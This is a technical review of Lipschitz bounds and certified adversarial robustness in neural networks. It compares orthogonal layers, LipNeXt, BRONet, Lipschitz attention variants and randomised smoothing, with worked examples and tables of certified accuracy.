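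Each of the 194 tokens splits its attention equally between the same two identical tokens, so the softmax slope has its maximum value of 1/2. All tokens lie on one line at distance R, so the norm of the token matrix is also as large as possible. The local bound of Yudin and colleagues is about 19,600 at this input, but the actual Jacobian norm is about 9.9. Shifting attention between two identical tokens doesn't change their average, so the Jacobian norm comes only from the direct effect of moving the tokens themselves.

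A bound for the whole region is much closer to the true value in this layer. With the same A, suppose one token is at distance R to the left of the origin, one is at distance R to the right, and the other 194 are at distance R above it. Each of the 194 gives the left and right tokens a score of 0 and all others a score of −100, so it divides its attention equally between two tokens that are far apart.

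If the left token moves up slightly and the right token moves down by the same amount, all 194 tokens shift their attention towards the right token, which changes their outputs. The total output changes about 985 times as much as the input. Adding the separate limits for values, keys and queries gives an upper bound of about 1,500, which is at most about 1.5 times too high for this A.

In this layer, the worst cases for token length, softmax slope and concentration of attention very nearly coincide, so a better proof could tighten the bound only slightly unless it restricted the inputs further. Trained score matrices may not allow the worst cases to coincide in this way. Still, measurements on BERT by Castin and colleagues suggest that an important cause of looseness is that worst-case inputs are far from real data, because sensitivity grew faster with text length on constructed tokens than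 on real text.

Layer normalisation and attention also have worst cases that conflict. Leaving out the learned scale and shift, a token with d entries and standard deviation s leaves the normalisation with length

√d · s/√(s² + ε).

The normalisation is steepest when a token's spread s is close to zero, but its output is then also close to zero, and short token vectors make attention less sensitive. Bounding each layer separately ignores this and combines the steepest slope with the greatest length, √d. If all tokens have the same spread, the product of the slope and the part of the attention bound that depends on squared token length is largest at s² = 2ε, where it is 38% of the value from the separate bounds. Treating the layers separately therefore loosens this part of the bound by a factor of about 2.6. Most of the factor of 316 remains, because tokens with such a small spread could make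 the combination almost that sensitive.

### Changing norms

A proof may bound a layer in one norm and then convert the result to another. The conversion has to cover every vector, including vectors that the layer never produces.

Yudin and colleagues show that the matrix of attention weights, P, has a Euclidean norm of at most √n, where n is the number of tokens. Each row of P sums to one, so its Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm is always 1, and converting to the Euclidean norm multiplies this by √n. For 196 tokens, the bound is 14. This is exact if all tokens attend only to the same token, but 14 times too high if all attention weights are equal.

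A standard inequality bounds the norm of P more closely, by the square root of its largest column sum, which is the total attention that the most-attended token receives. If no token receives more than 4 in total, the norm is at most 2. A certificate would have to show that this limit holds throughout the ball around the input.

Converting a bound from one norm to another doesn't always make it much looser. Dirksen and colleagues show that in their wide random networks without biases, the constant for input changes measured in the maximum norm is about √d times the Euclidean one. The network responds to all of its inputs to a similar degree, so changing them all together has nearly the largest effect that the conversion allows. But a proof that lost a factor of √196 at each of 24 layers would loosen the bound by a factor of about 3 × 10²⁷.

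### How much does each cause contribute?

*The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* measures the effect of rescaling in one trained network, a classifier of handwritten digits with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The product bound was 26.78. Finding the best scaling of the neurons lowered it to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE, the semidefinite method that works through the network layer by layer, gave a bound of 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds.

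Rescaling accounts for about half of the semidefinite method's advantage. It lowered the bound by a factor of 1.22, and the semidefinite method lowered it by a further factor of 1.23. The paper attributes more than half to rescaling, which is true of the absolute reduction (4.84 out of 8.90), but factors are a more natural measure because looseness multiplies. The paper reports that the difference between the methods nearly disappears in other cases, such as networks trained with an adaptive optimiser. It doesn't give the digit classifier's true Lipschitz constant, so we don't know how loose the final bound of 17.88 is.

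In Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer network with two inputs, the bound is loose by a factor of 1,126, which can be roughly split between causes. SeqLip removed a factor of 7.8 by accounting for how neighbouring layers align. The remaining factor of 144 must come mostly from interactions across several layers and from combinations of active neurons that no input produces.

The measurements of transformers by Castin and colleagues and by Yudin and colleagues do not show how much each cause contributes to the gap. The earlier rough calculation for Newhouse and colleagues' transformer with weight norms of 16 suggests that a large part comes from allowing activations to grow far beyond any observed on ordinary text, which accounted for about 221 of the bound's 275 orders of magnitude. If no input can produce such activations, a proof that tracked their size more closely could remove most of those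 221 orders of magnitude. If some unusual input can, part of the sensitivity the bound allows may be real, and only a bound restricted to more ordinary inputs could exclude it.

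## Can a network be built so that its bound is tight?

Dense and convolutional networks can be built so that the bound is nearly tight. If every layer preserves distances, the worst cases of successive layers always line up, and the product bound of 1 is close to the true constant. The largest networks of this kind have about two billion parameters and certify 41% of ImageNet images at the standard radius of 36/255. They lose some accuracy on unaltered images, mostly because of the margins they have to learn rather than the limit on the constant.

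### Why orthogonal layers remove the looseness

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length, because all its singular values equal 1. Since it scales every direction equally, the misalignment that loosens ordinary product bounds cannot occur. The product of a hundred orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so its product bound and true Lipschitz constant are both 1.

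The activation functions between layers can make the bound loose. ReLU sets the slope of every inactive neuron to zero, which shortens the gradient as it passes back through the network. If each of ten ReLU layers halves the gradient's squared length at some input, the slope there is only 1/32 of the bound.

In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) proved that training cannot fully avoid this loss. Suppose every weight matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1, and the activation function acts on each number separately, never decreases and has a slope of at most 1. If a single-output network of this kind has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, it must be linear.

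The function |x| illustrates the problem. The ReLU version, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has a product bound of 2, so scaling it down to a bound of 1 leaves only |x|/2. Anil and colleagues replace ReLU with sorting. Their simplest version, MaxMin, takes the neurons in pairs and outputs the larger value followed by the smaller one. It can compute |x| with a bound of 1:

1. The first matrix turns x into the pair (x, −x)/√2, which has the same length as x.
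2. Sorting gives (|x|, −|x|)/√2.
3. The output weights (1, −1)/√2 turn this into |x|.

Sorting reorders numbers, so its Jacobian is a permutation matrix and preserves the length of every gradient. The absolute value also preserves gradient length, because its slope is always 1 or −1. The two are equally expressive in the Euclidean norm. Rotating a pair of values by 45 degrees, taking the absolute value of their difference and rotating back gives exactly their maximum and minimum. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) describes a more general family, the Householder activations, which reflect a vector if it lies on one side of a plane and leave it unchanged otherwise.

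Anil and colleagues measured the effect of both changes. They trained small networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 to make their average outputs on real and computer-generated digits as different as possible. A network that uses more of its permitted slope achieves a larger difference. ReLU networks reached a difference of 0.95 with a limit only on each matrix's largest singular value, and 1.40 with orthogonal matrices. MaxMin networks reached 1.36 and 2.16 under the same two constraints, so the largest difference required both changes.

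They also trained digit classifiers with a bound of 10. The largest Jacobian norm that the ReLU network reached on its training data was about 8, while the sorting network came much closer to 10. The ReLU bound is therefore loose by a factor of only about 1.25. The greater drawback was that the ReLU network could compute less, because up to about 10% of its neurons were active for every training image and so behaved linearly.

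ReLU can still work inside a residual layer. For example, x − 2ReLU(x) equals −|x|, whose constant is 1, although the addition rule gives 3. The convex potential layer (CPL) generalises this to

x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b).

The residual layer's Jacobian is the identity minus a symmetric matrix with eigenvalues between 0 and 2, so its own eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) shows that residual ReLU networks of this type can approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 on a bounded region.

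### How to keep a matrix orthogonal

An ordinary training step changes each weight freely, so an orthogonal matrix does not stay orthogonal. *Parseval Networks* adds a penalty that pulls the matrix back, but this only keeps it approximately orthogonal. Most later methods train an unconstrained matrix V and convert it into an orthogonal matrix W before using it.

Two of the conversions start from A = V − Vᵀ, which is skew-symmetric, so its transpose is −A. The Cayley transform computes W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹, and the matrix exponential computes W = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …. If A is a 2 by 2 matrix with off-diagonal entries a and −a, both give a rotation. The Cayley transform rotates by twice the arctangent of a, and the exponential rotates by a radians, so when a is 1 the angles are 90 degrees and about 57 degrees.

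Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, use a block reflector instead:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

W reverses every direction spanned by the columns of V and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged. If V is the single column (1, −1), W swaps the two coordinates. V can have far fewer columns than rows, so the matrix to invert can be small. But W is always symmetric, so one layer can't produce most rotations, although several layers in sequence can.

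For a convolution with circular padding, the same formulas apply to the small matrix at each frequency. Applying them requires a Fourier transform and its inverse in every layer, with complex arithmetic in between.

Almost-orthogonal layers (AOL) need less computation. They divide each column of V by the square root of the sum of the absolute values in the matching row of VᵀV. For the earlier example matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), those sums are 2 and 3, and the rescaled matrix has singular values of 1 and 0.41. This guarantees that no singular value exceeds 1 but doesn't make them all equal to 1. Hu and colleagues report that training nevertheless brings these layers close to orthogonality.

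The choice between these methods has little effect on accuracy. Lai and colleagues put seven kinds of layer into the LiResNet architecture and trained the networks on CIFAR-10 with added synthetic images. Certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged from 76.4% to 78.3%. LiResNet's own convolutions, which are not orthogonal, scored 78.1%. LiResNet estimates each layer's norm by power iteration and penalises large values during training. The comparison is not quite even, because memory limits restricted some of the orthogonal versions to two or six convolutional layers instead of twelve.

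### When the constant is not quite 1

These guarantees also depend on how accurately the software computes the layers and their norms. Methods that cut off the exponential series after a few terms can produce layers with a Lipschitz constant above 1. Lai and colleagues also found that LOT, an orthogonal layer that computes a matrix square root by repeated approximation, lost its orthogonality for some starting weights even in 64-bit arithmetic. The block reflector needs no such approximation. But their full network, BRONet, begins with ordinary convolutions whose norms are only penalised during training, so its certificate also depends on computing those norms accurately.

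Brau and colleagues describe a more serious case, in which a team that formally verified a certifier found flaws in the reference code of GloRo, the earlier training method based on the product bound. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found adversarial examples within that radius. *Orthogonium* (2026), a software library of orthogonal and other 1-Lipschitz layers, includes unit tests for every layer.

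### LipNeXt

Larger networks took a lot of computation to train because of the conversion from V to W and the Fourier transforms, so Hu and colleagues designed LipNeXt to avoid both. It stores the orthogonal matrix X itself and updates it within the set of orthogonal matrices.

Each update first removes the part of the gradient that would break orthogonality. The optimiser, a version of Adam, turns the rest into a small skew-symmetric matrix Δ, and the new weights are X·exp(Δ). Because exp(Δ) is orthogonal, the new X is too. In two dimensions, this adds a small angle to a rotation.

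The learning rate is small, so Δ is usually small, and three to five terms of the exponential series are enough. With three terms and Hu and colleagues' size limit, one update increases a singular value by at most about two parts in ten million. These errors would still accumulate, so the method replaces X with the nearest orthogonal matrix at the end of every epoch. Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

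LipNeXt also needs a way to combine information from different parts of the image. Attention has no finite Lipschitz constant without extra restrictions, and orthogonal convolutions are slow, so Hu and colleagues shift some channels by one position instead. They shift a sixteenth of the channels in each of four directions (up, down, left and right) and leave the rest in place. With circular padding, this only rearranges numbers, so it preserves distances exactly.

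One block applies these steps:

1. Add a learned position value to each location in the image.
2. Rotate the channels at every location with an orthogonal matrix R.
3. Shift the selected channels.
4. Rotate back with Rᵀ, then apply a second orthogonal matrix and a bias.
5. Take the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

The rotation lets each block shift a different mixture of channels. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell from 85.0% to 62.2% without any shifts, and to 79.0% when every channel was shifted. Hu and colleagues suggest that shifting every channel removes information about where features were originally located.

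### Why shifts instead of small convolutions?

Hu and colleagues justify the design with a theorem. They state that, with circular padding, a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts its input and possibly changes the sign.

A kernel (a, b, c) on a row of five pixels illustrates the reason. The columns of the layer's matrix are shifted copies of the kernel, and in an orthogonal matrix they must be perpendicular. Columns two places apart overlap in only one entry, so ac must be zero. Neighbouring columns require ab + bc to be zero. Therefore only one of a, b and c can be non-zero, and it must be 1 or −1 because each column has length 1.

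The theorem is too broad as stated, because the published proof treats an inequality as an equality. On a row of four pixels, the kernel (1, 1, 1, −1)/2 also preserves distances. Exceptions like this need a kernel that is wide compared with the image, so they don't affect the small kernels networks normally use. The theorem doesn't rule out orthogonal convolutions that mix several channels, such as those in BRONet.

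### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table compares the three architectures. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images, and the last two columns give certified accuracy. All figures are percentages.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Synthetic images | Clean | 36/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet | 83M | no | 81.0 | 69.8 | 42.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68M | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 |
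| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 64M | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 45.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256M | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet | 83M | yes | 87.0 | 78.1 | 53.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68M | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 54.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 256M | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 54.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 512M | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 55.8 |
| ImageNet | LiResNet | 98M | no | 47.3 | 35.3 | 16.9 |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86M | no | 49.3 | 37.6 | 19.6 |
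| ImageNet | BRONet | 86M | yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | 21.6 |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 1B | no | 55.9 | 40.3 | no figure given |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt | 2B | no | 57.0 | 41.2 | no figure given |

On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 0.6 points higher than that of a similarly sized BRONet at a radius of 36/255, and 3.4 points higher at 108/255. Synthetic images matter more than the architecture, since adding four million of them raised BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 by 7.7 points.

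On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt's certified accuracy is only 0.5 points higher than that of a BRONet with less than a twentieth as many parameters. Unlike LipNeXt, that BRONet was trained on synthetic images, so LipNeXt may have room to improve. LipNeXt also trains quickly for its size. On the same hardware, an epoch took 8.9 minutes for the billion-parameter LipNeXt and 10.5 minutes for BRONet.

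Hu and colleagues trained a separate two-billion-parameter network for a radius of 1, about seven times the standard radius. It reached 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy. An earlier LiResNet with 51 million parameters reached 18.8% clean accuracy and 14.2% certified accuracy.

### What extra layers do when the bound stays at 1

In LipNeXt the bound stays at 1 at every depth, so extra layers don't shrink the certified radius for a given margin. Hu and colleagues tested their effect at a radius of 1 on 400 ImageNet classes, keeping 2,048 channels throughout:

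| Layers | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30.7% | 22.4% |
| 16 | 43.5% | 24.7% |
| 32 | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 64 | 47.0% | 26.9% |
| 128 | 47.5% | 26.8% |

Adding layers stops helping after about 64. From 8 to 128 layers, clean accuracy rises by 16.8 points, but certified accuracy rises by only 4.4. Most of the additional images that the deeper networks classify correctly have margins too small to certify.

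Adding width raised certified accuracy more than adding depth did for the same increase in parameters. In a network with 32 layers and 2,048 channels, quadrupling the depth raised it by 0.6 points, while doubling the width, which also quadruples the parameters, raised it by 3.8 points to 30.0%. Among networks with a billion parameters each, the one with 32 layers did best, ahead of a wider one with 8 layers (28.6%) and a narrower one with 128 (28.9%).

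### How much robustness do the certificates miss?

Lai and colleagues attacked a medium-sized BRONet with AutoAttack, the combination of strong attacks mentioned earlier. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.1%.

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2 |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4 |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2 |

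At a radius of 108/255, the network withstood the attack on 62.6% of images. Interpolation between the certified figures gives a radius of about 54/255 for the same share of images. The certified radii are therefore typically within a factor of about two of those estimated from the attack. By comparison, the product bound for ResNet50, an ordinary network, was about 10⁴⁰ times the measured sensitivity.

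A certificate can understate a network's robustness even when the Lipschitz bound is exact. Suppose a two-class network outputs the single score |x| + 0.1 and predicts the first class when the score is positive. At x = 1 the score is 1.1, so a Lipschitz constant of 1 certifies a radius of 1.1. But the score never falls below 0.1, so no change to the input can alter the prediction. The radius is calculated as if the score kept falling at its maximum rate, whereas here the score rises again once x passes zero. Brau and colleagues point out that the certificate is exact if the score equals the distance to the decision boundary.

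Ordinary networks can also be fragile despite a large margin, as Brau and colleagues show with one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 classified it with a margin of 10.2, but a change of length 0.07 reduced that margin to zero. Even a perfect certificate could therefore cover a radius of no more than 0.07, half the standard radius. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24 for the same image, which corresponds to a margin of only about 0.34. In this example, the second network was more robust as well as easier to certify.

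### Does limiting the constant cost accuracy?

The influential paper *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) argues that existing methods do limit the functions a network can represent. In a ReLU network with a given product bound in the maximum norm, the output can bend only a limited amount along a straight line through the input space. The sizes of all the changes in slope, plus the sizes of the slopes at the two ends, add up to at most twice the product bound.

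For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and has size 1 at each end. These add up to 4, so the product bound must be at least half that, 2, although the true Lipschitz constant is 1. A zigzag with ten turns and slopes of 1 and −1 needs a bound of at least 11. Limiting the product bound therefore prevents a ReLU network from learning many functions that are not especially sensitive to their input.

Huster and colleagues extended the claim to the Euclidean norm by assuming that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its largest absolute row sum. This is false, because a column of two ones has a spectral norm of √2 and a largest row sum of 1. Anil and colleagues proved a limitation of ReLU networks that does hold in the Euclidean norm.

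Neither result shows that a low Lipschitz constant itself reduces accuracy. Huster and colleagues proved that if points of different classes are always more than c apart, some function with a constant of 2/c classifies them all correctly and certifies a radius of c/2. In their measurements, 95% of CIFAR-10 images were at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class. That would allow a certified radius of 2.29, about 16 times the standard one. But their function memorises the examples, and they expect it to do poorly on new images.

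Replacing ReLU with sorting removes this obstacle. Anil and colleagues proved that networks that sort their activations can approximate any single-output function whose Lipschitz constant is 1 on a bounded region. Their proof assumes a limit on the sum of absolute values in each row of every weight matrix after the first. They left open whether the result also holds when every matrix instead has a spectral norm of at most 1.

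*Pay attention to your loss* (2021) addresses what its title calls misconceptions about these networks. The main point in their favour is that dividing a classifier's scores by its Lipschitz constant changes no prediction, so a function with a constant of 1 can have any decision boundary that a network with a finite constant can.

However, the rescaled scores may be very close together. With two classes and a margin of 0.34, softmax gives the correct class a probability of only 58%, so the cross-entropy loss stays high even when the answer is correct. Dividing the scores by a temperature of 0.05 before the softmax raises the probability to 99.9%. Lowering the temperature shifts the emphasis of training from larger margins to classifying more images correctly.

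The two largest LipNeXt networks show how much the training target matters. They have the same architecture and limit on their Lipschitz constant, but different training settings, including the target radius. The one trained for a radius of 36/255 has a clean accuracy of 57.0%, and the one trained for a radius of 1 has 41.0%, a 16-point difference that the Lipschitz limit can't explain.

Lai and colleagues nevertheless argue that a low constant limits what a network can learn. Their bound on a network's capacity is proportional to the constant divided by the desired margin. Rescaling the scores changes the constant and the margin by the same factor, so the limit depends on the certified radius the network has to achieve. They designed a loss that stops rewarding increases in margin on images whose margins are already large, so the network can improve on the others. On a smaller CIFAR-10 network,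 this loss raised certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 29.2% to 32.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.5% to 76.9%.

In practice, a difference in clean accuracy remains. Without synthetic images, the best LipNeXt reached 85.0% on CIFAR-10, while the 32-layer network with batch normalisation in Sedghi and colleagues' experiments reached 94.7%. Synthetic images brought LipNeXt to 92.7%, which suggests that much of the shortfall comes from too little training data. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 points of certified accuracy. At that rate, large further gains would need many times more data.

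### The maximum norm

A Euclidean certificate gives a much smaller radius in the maximum norm, because an attacker can then change every pixel value by the full radius. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, a Euclidean radius of 108/255 guarantees robustness only to changes of up to 1.95/255 per value.

Building the network for the maximum norm directly is harder. The only square matrices that preserve this norm exactly reorder a vector's entries and change some of their signs. They can't mix features, so there is no useful counterpart to a rotation. Matrices that mix features must shrink some signals, and the shrinkage accumulates with depth. Huster and colleagues found deeper networks difficult to train with a penalty on this norm, even though Anil and colleagues showed theoretically that suitable sorting networks exist.

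Interval propagation, which tracks a range of values for every neuron, currently works better for this norm. Lai and colleagues quote certified accuracies of 62.7% at 2/255 for one network trained this way and 35.3% at 8/255 for others. The large BRONet kept 68.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255 but only 21.0% at 8/255. Certified accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under attack, so no better proof could bring this BRONet up to 35.3% at 8/255.

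### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing classifies an input by majority vote over noisy copies of it, and its Lipschitz bound comes from the noise instead of the network's layers. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the two leading classes have probabilities p₁ and p₂, the certified radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)), where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is about 0.64. Brau and colleagues explain that this works because Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ for any original network. The method can therefore certify a classifier with ordinary attention layers. However, there is a small chance that a certificate is false, and Hu and colleagues say the method needs thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, compared with one for LipNeXt.

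## Does changing attention give transformers useful guarantees?

Removing attention is the only one of the three ways to make a transformer easier to certify that has so far given high certified accuracy. Replacing attention with a Lipschitz version gives the layer a finite Lipschitz constant, but few or none of the resulting networks' predictions can be certified. Training ordinary attention with an added penalty reduces accuracy only slightly and helps against weak attacks, but it gives no guarantee for any prediction, and most of the benefit disappears under stronger attacks.

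### Attention weights based on distance

After proving that ordinary attention has no finite global constant, Kim and colleagues proposed L2 attention. It replaces the dot product of a query and a key with the squared distance between them, so that the weight token i gives token j is proportional to

exp(−‖qᵢ − kⱼ‖²/√d),

where qᵢ is the query, kⱼ is the key and d is the number of entries in each.

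In the earlier example with tokens at 0, t and −t, ordinary attention gives the zero token equal weights no matter how far away the others are. Under L2 attention, a distant token's weight falls much faster than its distance grows. If queries and keys equal the tokens, the derivative at the zero token when t = 10 is 1 under L2 attention, compared with 67 under ordinary attention. The L2 attention derivative there is at most about 1.65 for any t.

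Attention that weights tokens by distance has a finite Lipschitz constant only if queries and keys share a weight matrix. Suppose a token's key is the token itself and its query is twice the token. A token at t has the query 2t, which is equally far from its own key at t and from the key of a second token at 3t. Both tokens get half the weight however large t is, and the derivative of the first token's output with respect to the second token is ½ − t², whose magnitude grows without bound. With a shared matrix, every token is at distance zero from itself, so a distant token can't get equal weight. Sharing the matrix also makes attention less flexible, because no token can give another more weight than it gives itself.

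The proof limits the average squared distance from a token to the others, weighted by its own attention. With distances measured after the query weights and the scaling, this average is at most c, where

c · e^(c+1) = n − 1.

The value of c is about 3.1 for 196 tokens and 4.4 for 1,000. The resulting Lipschitz bounds are of order log n in the maximum norm and √n log n in the Euclidean norm. They hold for all inputs, whereas the bounds for ordinary attention require a limit on the length of the token vectors.

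For one head whose weight matrices all have norm 1, the Euclidean bound is √(n/d) · (4c + 1), or about 24 for n = 196 tokens and d = 64 entries per query. The bound is this low partly because the design includes an extra matrix, which shrinks the output at least eightfold in this case. Scaling the output back up eightfold would raise the bound to about 190.

Kim and colleagues also searched for the inputs at which a one-dimensional layer with 100 to 1,000 tokens is most sensitive. In the maximum norm, the largest sensitivity they found grew with the number of tokens at nearly the same rate as the bound. The bound's growth rate is therefore probably right, although the bound may be too high by a constant factor.

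### L2 attention in trained networks

Kim and colleagues trained transformers to predict the next character in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. The "contractive" version divides each L2 attention layer by its maximum-norm bound, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The table shows the test loss (lower is better) with a fixed learning rate.

| Attention | 2 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers | Best at any depth |
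|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.061 | 1.017 | training failed | training failed | 1.017 |
| L2, shared matrix | 1.168 | 1.024 | 1.008 | 1.027 | 1.008 |
| L2, contractive | 1.246 | 1.079 | 1.060 | 1.029 | 1.029 |

L2 attention is less accurate than dot-product attention in shallow networks but almost as accurate in deep ones, partly because it trains stably at depths where dot-product attention does not. In separate runs with a tuned learning rate, replacing dot products with distances hardly changed the loss, and using the same matrix for queries and keys raised it slightly.

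These networks as a whole still have no useful Lipschitz bound. Each residual connection around a contractive layer can multiply the bound by up to 2, so 16 such layers can multiply it by up to 65,536. The method also does not limit the Lipschitz constants of the dense sublayers. Kim and colleagues wanted invertible layers, so their main experiments include no adversarial attacks or robustness certificates.

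CertViT, a method from 2023, certifies vision transformers that use L2 attention. It takes networks pre-trained on ImageNet and alternates between shrinking their weights and recovering accuracy. *LIPSHIFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) includes a comparison in which CertViT classified 75.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly but certified only 33.1% at the standard radius of 36/255. On Tiny-ImageNet it classified 36.3% correctly and certified 2.3%.

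### LipsFormer

*LipsFormer* (2023) compares queries and keys by direction instead of distance. It divides each vector by its length before taking the dot product, so the score is a scaled cosine and cannot grow with the length of the token vectors. The division needs a small added constant to keep its slope bounded, as in layer normalisation.

LipsFormer also replaces layer normalisation with CenterNorm, which subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. With a learned scale of 1, CenterNorm's Lipschitz constant is at most d/(d − 1), or about 1.001 for tokens with 768 entries. LipsFormer also gives each residual branch a small weight.

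LipsFormer's Lipschitz constant is therefore finite, but it still depends on the weight matrices, and nothing limits their size during training. When Newhouse and colleagues retrained the architecture on text, the bound on its Lipschitz constant was 10¹³⁰. Menon and colleagues also object that the original LipsFormer paper reports neither an estimate of the network's constant nor its accuracy under attack.

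Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *ART*, tested such networks under attack. They trained small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and let the attacker change each pixel value by up to 8/255. The FGSM attack takes one step along the gradient, and their version of PGD takes two.

| Attention | Clean accuracy | FGSM | PGD, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.1% | 45.6% | 22.4% |
| L2 | 79.7% | 40.0% | 13.4% |
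| LipsFormer | 71.1% | 31.5% | 4.2% |

Both Lipschitz versions were less accurate than the ordinary network on unaltered images and easier to attack. The same was true on CIFAR-10 for the two other transformer architectures in the study. Under PGD, the ordinary network kept 26% of its clean accuracy and LipsFormer kept only 6%, so lower clean accuracy does not explain the greater vulnerability. A finite Lipschitz constant does not by itself protect a network if the constant is large compared with the margins.

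### A transformer that is 1-Lipschitz in the query

*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, from February 2026, proves a constant of 1 for one part of the input. It separates the query x, the token whose output we want, from the context y₁, …, yₙ, the tokens it attends to. The attention layer computes

x − η(p₁Ay₁ + … + pₙAyₙ),

where the weight pⱼ is proportional to exp(xᵀAyⱼ) and η is a step size.

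Because the same matrix A produces both the scores and the values, the sum in brackets is the gradient of a convex function of x, and the layer is one step of gradient descent on that function. Its Jacobian with respect to x is I − ηC, where C is the covariance matrix of the vectors Ayⱼ under the attention weights. The eigenvalues of C lie between zero and the largest ‖Ayⱼ‖². If η is at most 2 divided by that value, the Jacobian's eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1, and the layer cannot move two queries further apart.

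For a context of 0, 10 and −10 with A = 1, the largest permitted step is 0.02. At x = 0 the covariance is 66.7, so the derivative is 1 − 0.02 × 66.7, or −0.33. A network of any depth that alternates these layers with suitable dense layers also has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the query.

This guarantee requires a fixed context, but an attacker who alters an image changes its patches, which are the context. Many vision transformers compute their prediction from an extra learned token that starts as the same vector for every image. With that token as the query, the guarantee would cover none of the attacker's changes.

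For changes in the context, the paper proves only that some finite constant K exists, which depends on the input region and the number of layers. It measures these changes by the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average distance the tokens can move to turn one context into the other. Moving one of n tokens by a distance of 1 therefore changes the context by at most 1/n.

In self-attention every token is both a query and part of the context, so each output moves by at most its own token's movement plus K times the average movement of all tokens. Summing over the tokens gives a Euclidean bound of 1 + K, with no factor of √n. But the paper gives no value for K, and K may be very large, since the length-independent bound for ordinary attention grew exponentially with the size of the scores.

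The main theorem shows that these networks can approximate any single-output function that obeys the same two limits. It doesn't cover classifiers that output several scores, or show how accurate a trained network would be. The permitted step size depends on the range of inputs that reaches each layer, and the paper describes this range as difficult to estimate. The paper also mentions an anonymous 2026 submission, *Globally 1-Lipschitz Attention Without Sequence-Length Dependence*, that builds a layer from a similar gradient flow.

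### Replacing attention with shifts

Menon and colleagues' LipShiFT has no attention. It builds on ShiftViT, which keeps the overall layout of a vision transformer but, like LipNeXt, mixes information between patches by shifting some channels.

Menon and colleagues also replaced GELU with the sorting activation MaxMin, the original normalisation with CenterNorm, and the dense sublayers with linear residual convolutions. The training loss uses the network's Lipschitz bound to penalise margins too small for certification. The table gives accuracies in percent, with certificates and attacks at a Euclidean radius of 36/255.

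| Dataset | Synthetic images | Clean | Certified | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | no | 71.8 | 63.2 | 65.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | yes | 73.6 | 65.2 | 66.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | no | 43.3 | 34.1 | 37.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | yes | 44.5 | 35.8 | 37.8 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | no | 36.2 | 28.1 | 32.1 |

Certified accuracy is only 1.3 to 4 percentage points below accuracy under attack, so the certificates underestimate robustness only slightly. On Tiny-ImageNet, LipShiFT is about as accurate as CertViT on unaltered images and certifies twelve times as many images.

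The networks' Lipschitz bounds are not especially low. The CIFAR-10 network trained without synthetic images has a bound of 192, so by the basic formula a prediction needs a margin of about 38 to be certified at the standard radius. The Tiny-ImageNet network has a bound of 26.7 but a much lower certified accuracy, because its margins are also smaller.

One step in the calculation is doubtful. Menon and colleagues multiply the network's bound by 1 minus the dropout rate, the share of values that training randomly sets to zero. This is valid only if the network shrinks its signals by the same factor at inference. PyTorch, which they used, normally rescales signals during training and leaves them unchanged at inference. If they kept that default, a dropout rate of 0.1 would make the certified radii 11% too large. Their test results are consistent with this problem, since the highest dropout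 rate gave the lowest clean accuracy but the highest certified accuracy, which they attribute to this scaling.

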